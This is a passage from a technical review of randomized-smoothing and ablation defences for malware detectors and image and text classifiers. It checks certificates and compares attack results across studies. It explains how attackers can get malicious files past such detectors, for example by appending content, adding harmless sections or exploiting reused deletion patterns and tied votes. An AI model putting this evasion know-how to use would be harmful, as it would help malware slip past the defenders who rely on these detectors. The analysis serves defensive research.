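| Levine and Feizi, all bands, ImageNet | 224 | exact | 2.5 s |
| Levine and Feizi, all bands, CIFAR-10 | 32 | exact | 0.006 s |

(The times for program files are averages over the Sleipnir2 test set. The networks and hardware differ, so only large differences between the rows mean much.)

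The undefended malware detector took about 0.02 seconds per file, so the deletion defence was nearly 800 times slower, mostly because its code for making the copies was unoptimised. Deleting whole machine instructions instead of bytes took about twice as long.

The amount of data the base classifier must process gives a fairer idea of the unavoidable computation. If 99.5% of a million-byte program is removed from each copy, 5,000 shortened copies contain about 25 million bytes in total. The same number of masked copies contain five billion, and separate chunks contain one million.

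A defender who only needs a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. The procedure returns the top label only if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains.

Voting over all the chunks makes steps 1 to 3 unnecessary and removes the 5% chance of error. Levine and Feizi got higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by counting every band. Most of the gain must come from counting the runner-up's votes, which the sampled version had ignored. They attribute the gain partly to the absence of sampling error, but that can explain very little of it. With four-pixel bands and 5 × 5 patches, a label needs more than 24 of the 32 votes, or 75%, to be sure of a majority. A label with 25 votes has 78.1%, and 10,000 random samples would almost always put the bound near 77.4%, still comfortably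 above 75%.

### The ideal classifier and the one that runs

The proofs apply to an ideal smoothed classifier, which returns the label that would win a vote over all possible ablated copies of the input. The software estimates that label from a sample of the copies. Levine and Feizi point out that their bound applies to the ideal classifier's label on an altered image, but not necessarily to an estimate of that label.

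The difference matters most near the edge of the radius. The file with 990 votes is certified for 131 edits, but after the worst edits of that number, the proof guarantees "harmful" only 50.17% of the vote. The ideal classifier still returns "harmful", but a plain majority over 1,000 fresh copies would return the other label about 45% of the time. An attacker who can submit the edited file repeatedly would soon succeed. If the detector abstains when the vote is close, it will abstain on the edited file nearly every time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force abstentions in this way.

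One suggestion is to certify a smaller radius, within which the winning label keeps a clear margin. Requiring that label to keep 55% of the vote after an attack, instead of 50%, reduces the file's certified radius from 131 edits to 113. At 55%, a majority vote over 1,000 randomly ablated copies gives the wrong label less than 0.1% of the time.

The defender must also draw new copies for every input. Reusing the same 1,000 deletion patterns would save time, but an attacker who learns them can change the bytes that survive in the most copies. In a million-byte file with 99.5% deletion, the average byte survives in five of the 1,000 copies, but about 65 bytes survive in 16 or more. Overwriting 50 of those puts a changed byte into about 55% of the copies, enough to overturn a unanimous vote. With fresh patterns, 50 changes would affect only 22% of the copies.

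### A certificate from the wrong theorem

Even a correct vote count does not give a valid certificate if the radius formula was derived for a different kind of randomness. *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, from April 2026, makes this mistake. Its detector works on a list of numerical features instead of bytes. It sets a random 20% of the feature groups to zero, then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features. After a vote over 50 such copies, it calculates a lower bound *p* on the winner's share and reports a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

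Cohen and colleagues proved the formula for the case where every feature receives noise. A feature without noise keeps its exact value, so the base classifier can respond to even the smallest change in it.

Suppose the base classifier uses a single feature and labels a program "harmful" if the feature's value is at least 1. (The detector's decision trees are built from comparisons like this.) An attacker then lowers the program's value from exactly 1 to 0.999.

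| What happens to the feature | Share of copies | Label at 1 | Label at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept without noise | 72% | harmful | harmless |
| Kept with noise | 8% | harmful in half | harmful in about half |
| Set to zero | 20% | harmless | harmless |
| **Total vote for "harmful"** | | **76%** | **4%** |

The feature's group has an 80% chance of surviving, and the feature then has a 90% chance of getting no noise, which gives a combined chance of 72%. A change of 0.001 reduces the vote for "harmful" from 76% to 4%.

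The published procedure would still certify the original. If the classifier labels 38 of the 50 copies "harmful", the procedure's lower bound is about 54%, and the formula gives a radius of 0.03, which is thirty times the change that overturned the vote.

The paper also searches for the largest σ at which the bound stays above one half, to report the largest possible radius. In this example, the search would never end. Half the time, noise of any size pushes the value below 1, so the vote stays at 76% as σ grows, and the reported radius grows with σ.

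A more cautious bound on the vote share wouldn't help. Because 72% of the copies show the feature's exact value, a base classifier could give one label to every copy of the original program and a different label to 72% of the copies of the altered program. At these settings, no proof that uses only the vote share can certify any program against any change, however small.

Adding noise to every feature and then removing groups would repair the method. The removal then counts as part of the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random. The vote shares would have to be measured again, since the base classifier would receive far noisier data.

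### Checking a certificate

Four checks catch most of the errors that make a certificate void or misleading.

- **The random step is the one in the theorem.** The software has to remove or alter content exactly as the proof assumes, at the same rate and for every position. The defender has to switch off any minimum copy length used in training, for example. The radius formula also has to cover the worst case, which rules out RanMASK's correction factor and the chunk defence's margin for appended bytes.

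- **The proof covers truncation and parsing.** Suppose a detector cuts long files to 2 MB and then deletes bytes at random. If someone removes bytes near the front of a longer file, bytes from beyond the cut move into view, so the detector sees insertions as well as deletions. With 90% of the vote at 99.5% deletion, the radius against deletions alone then drops from 321 to 101. Cutting the shortened copies instead keeps the larger radius, because the cut becomes part of the base classifier. Disassemblers and programs that split text into words need the same scrutiny.

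- **The radius has a unit.** A certificate for 16 colour values covers only five whole pixels, and one for 137 bytes is not the same guarantee as one for 137 instructions.

- **Abstentions count as failures.** With 100 copies per picture, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was right on 65% of pictures, wrong on 23% and abstained on 12%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise its accuracy to 74%, above the 69% it reached with 10,000 copies, when it abstained on only 1%. The operator also has to decide what happens to an input without a label. If a malware detector lets such files through, an attacker only needs to make it abstain.

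## Testing the finished classifier with attacks

A certificate sets a lower limit on the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, because no change of the stated kind and size can alter the label. A successful attack sets an upper limit, because it is an example of a change that does. Tests are the only evidence of robustness for inputs without a certificate and for attacks larger than the certificate covers.

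Testing can also reveal mistakes in the proof or the code. If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, either there is such a mistake or the sampled vote share was too high, which should happen for at most 5% of certificates. Tests on short files could have revealed that the chunk-voting rule for appended bytes can require one vote too few.

### Attacking a vote

The strongest attacks on neural networks usually follow gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A vote count changes only in whole numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and these attacks cannot use it. If an attack fails for this reason, the classifier may still be easy to fool.

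Testers can get around this in two ways. One is to average the base classifier's scores across the randomly ablated copies instead of counting its labels, because the scores change smoothly and so provide a gradient. The other is to submit many altered inputs and keep the alterations that lower the correct label's score. This second method needs no gradient, but the score fluctuates with the random copies, so each query must use enough of them to distinguish a real drop from random variation.

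*RS-Del* shows that a defence can look almost perfect when it is tested only with attacks made against an undefended detector. An attack that moves code around inside a program evaded the undefended detector on 74% of files, but the same altered files evaded the *RS-Del* detector only 0.4% of the time. When the attack was adapted to *RS-Del* by averaging scores, it succeeded on 57% of files.

Another attack, GAMMA, adds sections taken from harmless programs. With GAMMA, the order was reversed. Attacking *RS-Del* directly succeeded on 54% of files, while files prepared against the undefended detector evaded *RS-Del* 99.6% of the time. The best attack found sets the upper limit on robustness, so *RS-Del* should be judged by the 99.6% figure.

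*Towards Certified Malware Detection* tests its detector on programs rewritten by an automatic engine. The engine does not search for the detector's weaknesses, so good results on these programs would be closer to the 0.4% test than to the 57% one.

### Eight pixels certified, 31 to break

Levine and Feizi give the clearest measurement of the gap between certified and observed robustness, because their attack searches for the smallest change that works. They ran the query-based Pointwise attack on their MNIST classifier with 45 pixels kept, starting from ten random points per image and taking the best result. Each query used 10,000 ablated copies to keep the scores stable, which took so much computation that they tested only 275 images.

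The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with a median certified radius of eight. The attack's inventors had reported medians of nine pixels for an ordinary network and 22 for the best defence they tried. Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, so forcing a wrong label would usually take at least as many pixels.

The true median could be anywhere between the two limits. A better attack might need far fewer than 31 pixels, and the proof certainly understates robustness because it assumes that every copy containing a changed pixel is misclassified. With 31 pixels changed, about 85% of copies contain at least one changed pixel, but the average copy has fewer than two among its 45. The typical image kept its label almost up to that point, so the base classifier must have classified many of the altered copies correctly.

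Text classifiers can also resist attacks much larger than their certificates cover, though this depends on the task. Huang and colleagues used TextFooler to attack *CERT-ED* at a setting that can certify at most six edits. Accuracy under attack was 95% on emails, compared with 36% for the undefended model, and 54% on film reviews, compared with 8%. Some of the failures on reviews may not be mistakes, since swapping a few words can change a review's correct label.

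### Nine attacks on chunk voting

Saha and colleagues tested their chunk-voting malware detector with nine attacks, using 200 malicious files that the detector had labelled correctly. For the first eight attacks in the table, the tester had full access to the model and used gradients from the base classifiers where necessary. The ninth, GAMMA, used only queries. The table shows the percentage of files that evaded detection under each attack.

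| Attack | Undefended | 4 chunks | 8 chunks | 12 chunks | 16 chunks | 24 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes appended at the end | 82.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slack space filled | 79.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DOS header extended | 98 | 72 | 78 | 12.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DOS header rewritten in full | 49.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| DOS header rewritten in part | 16.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
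| Other header fields changed | 26.5 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code moved | 89.5 | 42 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Instructions rewritten in place | 18 | 9.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless sections added (GAMMA) | 24 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The defence did better than the undefended detector in every row, including the two attacks that change code throughout the file, which its certificates don't cover. The test used only 200 files, so small differences mean little. For example, the 10% and 7% for appended bytes are 20 files and 14 files.

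The DOS header sits at the start of the file, so rewriting it affects one chunk and can change only one vote. With an even number of chunks, one vote overturns the label "harmful" only if the original vote was a tie. At least 83 of the 200 files must therefore have been tied 2–2 or 4–4, and the detector called them harmful only because it breaks ties that way.

The empty chunks of short programs probably explain this. A program under 512 KB occupies only the first of four chunks, and the other three, which are empty, vote the same way for every such program. For the detector to label both harmful and harmless short programs correctly, one empty chunk must vote "harmful" and two "harmless". Every short harmful program then ties 2–2, and an attacker who can change the first chunk's vote can fool the detector. Tied votes have no certificate, which would also explain how extending the header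 could succeed on 72% of files even though Saha and colleagues count that attack as covered.

If so, the low success of appended bytes is suspicious. The attack added 10 KB, which for most short programs would fall in the same decisive chunk, yet it succeeded on 10% of files instead of 82.5%. The first chunk's model may be harder to fool, but the search also ran for only ten iterations. Saha and colleagues noticed that it failed on some files where the network's score was 1.0, so close to the maximum that there was almost no gradient to follow.

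The near-zero rates with 16 or more chunks need similar caution, because those versions are less accurate on unaltered files. Part of that loss may come from empty chunks outvoting the rest, so that the classifier labels every short program harmful. Attacks that leave the padding alone would then fail on short programs, but the classifier couldn't tell which of those programs were harmful. The published accuracies combine harmful and harmless files, so they can't show whether this happens.

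### Six attacks on random deletion

*RS-Del* reports attacks on 500 malicious files from its Sleipnir2 collection and 100 from VTFeed. The defence deleted 97% of the bytes and took a vote over 100 copies of each file. The attacks could make any number of edits. Each attack had five attempts per file, with up to 200 search steps per attempt, and succeeded if any attempt evaded detection. The table shows the percentage of files that evaded detection.

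| Attack | Sleipnir2, undefended | Sleipnir2, *RS-Del* | VTFeed, undefended | VTFeed, *RS-Del* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code moved, using gradients | 73.8 | 56.7 | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Slack space filled, using gradients | 57.9 | 85.3 | 96.0 | 43.9 |
| DOS header rewritten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Header fields changed | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Code moved, using queries | 0.8 | 0 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Harmless sections added (GAMMA) | 99.2 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 100 |

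The team report that *RS-Del* had the lowest attack success rate in four of the six attacks, which is correct if a tie counts. However, three of those four hardly worked on the undefended detector either. Only moving code with gradients was a serious threat on both collections, and *RS-Del* reduced its success rate by about 17 percentage points on one and 20 on the other.

Results for the other two attacks depend on the collection. Filling slack space worked much better against *RS-Del* than against the undefended detector on Sleipnir2, but much worse on VTFeed. The team suggests that this attack and GAMMA change so much of a file that they obscure the signs of harm. This explanation fits GAMMA, which typically added megabytes, but it does not explain why the defence helped against slack filling on VTFeed and hurt on Sleipnir2.

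These tests provide little evidence about whether the certificates are correct. At 97% deletion, no certificate covers more than 22 bytes. The team write that both header attacks tend to fall within their certificates, but at this deletion rate only the attack on header fields typically could, since it edits a median of 17 bytes. An attack that fools the undefended detector on fewer than 1% of files is also a poor check on the code. Even an attack that fails on all 500 files leaves some doubt, since one with a true success rate of 0.6% would do so about 5% of the time.

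### A comparison at 3% deletion

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* compares three ablation defences directly: random masking, random deletion and chunk voting. For each of three networks, Gibert and colleagues trained an undefended detector and one with each defence. They then attacked the detectors with 500 malicious files, using a genetic search that repeatedly alters a set of candidate files and keeps the ones with the best scores. With ten candidates and at most 50 steps, the search tried up to roughly 500 versions of each file.

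The table shows the percentage of files that each detector still caught after the attack placed 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end of the file. The last column shows the percentage that chunk voting was certified to catch.

| Network | Undefended | Masking | Deletion | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 85.0 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| MalConvGCT | 70.2 | 96.0 | 68.8 | 96.2 | 94.4 |
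| AvastConv | 93.6 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 93.0 | 92.8 |

Random deletion looks worse than no defence on every network. But Gibert and colleagues say they deleted each byte with a probability of 3%, "as in their original papers". *RS-Del* used deletion rates from 90% to 99.9%, and 97% when testing attacks. Someone may have confused the share deleted with the share kept, which is 3% when the deletion rate is 97%.

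At 3% deletion, each byte remains in 97% of copies, so an attacker who changes one byte can affect nearly every vote, and the largest possible certified radius is zero. The masking defence hid only 20% of the bytes, so its largest possible radius is also zero. Neither random defence in the comparison could therefore certify any file against even a one-byte change.

The running times suggest that the experiment deleted 3% of the bytes, not 97%, so the mistake is probably not in the text alone. On an ordinary processor, MalConvGCT took 0.058 seconds for a whole file and 1.33 seconds for 20 copies with deletion, or 0.066 seconds per copy. Copies that had lost 97% of their bytes should have been far quicker. The pattern was the same for AvastConv, and deletion was only 5% to 9% faster than masking, which does not shorten the copies. The times would also fit 97% deletion if the software padded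 the shortened copies back to full length, and only the experiment's code could rule that out.

If the deletion rate was 3%, the deletion column describes a detector that the *RS-Del* team never proposed, so it can't show how theirs would perform. Deleting 97% might not have protected it either, because the team's own slack-filling test at that rate fooled *RS-Del* on 85% of files in one collection and 44% in the other. Chunk voting may well be the better defence against large blocks of added content, but this comparison can't show by how much.

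The search was also weak. It lowered undefended MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 85.0%, so it fooled the model on about one detected file in ten. Saha and colleagues' gradient attack appended a similar amount and fooled their undefended MalConv on 82.5% of files. The two file collections differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that their genetic search is less effective than a gradient attack.

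The results of the combined attack also suggest that the attacks were weak. This attack extends the header, enlarges sections, adds harmless sections and appends 10,000 bytes in the same file. Undefended MalConvGCT still caught 81.0% of the modified files, but only 62.6% when the attack only enlarged sections. An attack that can change more bytes should evade detection at least as often, so 50 steps were probably too few to make use of the extra bytes.

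A weak search makes every defence look better than it is, but some comparisons still hold. The certified share for chunk voting is a lower limit however good the attack is, apart from the small error in the rule for appended bytes. A better attack could only reduce the other detectors' results. For MalConv, chunk voting's 95.4% is therefore a real advantage over the other three detectors as tested.

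The ranking of the detectors is less certain elsewhere. On AvastConv, the undefended detector caught slightly more attacked files than chunk voting did, because its accuracy was higher before the attack. On MalConvGCT, masking caught 96.0%, above chunk voting's certified 94.4%, so only a stronger attack could show which is better. Against GAMMA, chunk voting on MalConvGCT caught 93.0%, the lowest of the four detectors.

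Chunk voting performed best against the combined attack on all three networks, catching 85.2% for MalConv, 83.0% for MalConvGCT and 79.2% for AvastConv. Random deletion caught 66.0%, 66.8% and 29.2%, but the random deletion figures have the same 3% problem.

### What a working program rules out

*RS-Del* argues that the proofs are too pessimistic about program files, because a real attacker has to keep the program running. Tests support this for some attacks. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, rewriting instructions in place fooled the undefended detector on only 18% of files, while moving code fooled it on 89.5%. There are limited ways to vary a program's existing instructions harmlessly, but an attacker can add megabytes of data that the program never uses. GAMMA exploits this, and *RS-Del* failed against it almost completely. Chunk voting also fails once the added content is about as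 large as the original file. Because attackers must keep the program working, small certificates are more reassuring against scattered edits, but hardly more reassuring against insertions.

### Comparing detectors on equal terms

These malware studies used different files, search methods and attack sizes, so their success rates cannot be ranked against each other. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by training 30 detectors, including both random and chunk-based defences, on the same data. They attack each detector with increasing strength, from negligible changes to megabytes of injected content, and plot the detection rate against the edit distance. On almost every criterion, detectors that use hand-designed measurements of a program did better than networks that read raw bytes.

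Their robustness score is the area under that curve, so it depends mostly on how well a detector withstands large attacks and very little on the range that random deletion can certify. If the largest attack changes 2 MB, performance against attacks of up to 10,000 bytes makes up 0.5% of the score.

False alarms also complicate the comparison, because a detector that labels everything harmful withstands every attack. Ponte and colleagues set ordinary detectors to a false alarm rate of 1% but leave the certified ones at a plain majority vote, arguing that changing their output might interfere with the certificate. Adjusting the base classifier instead, as was done for *RS-Del*, does not affect the certificate.

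Speed may determine whether these defences are practical on ordinary computers. Ponte and colleagues point out that such computers often cannot make hundreds of predictions per file. In Gibert and colleagues' tests, undefended MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file without a graphics processor. Chunk voting took 0.054 seconds, and random deletion took 0.27 seconds with 20 copies and 1.42 seconds with 100. The extra copies barely improved accuracy on unaltered files, but they can increase the number of bytes certified. At 97% deletion, 20 unanimous votes certify only 14 bytes out of a maximum of 22.
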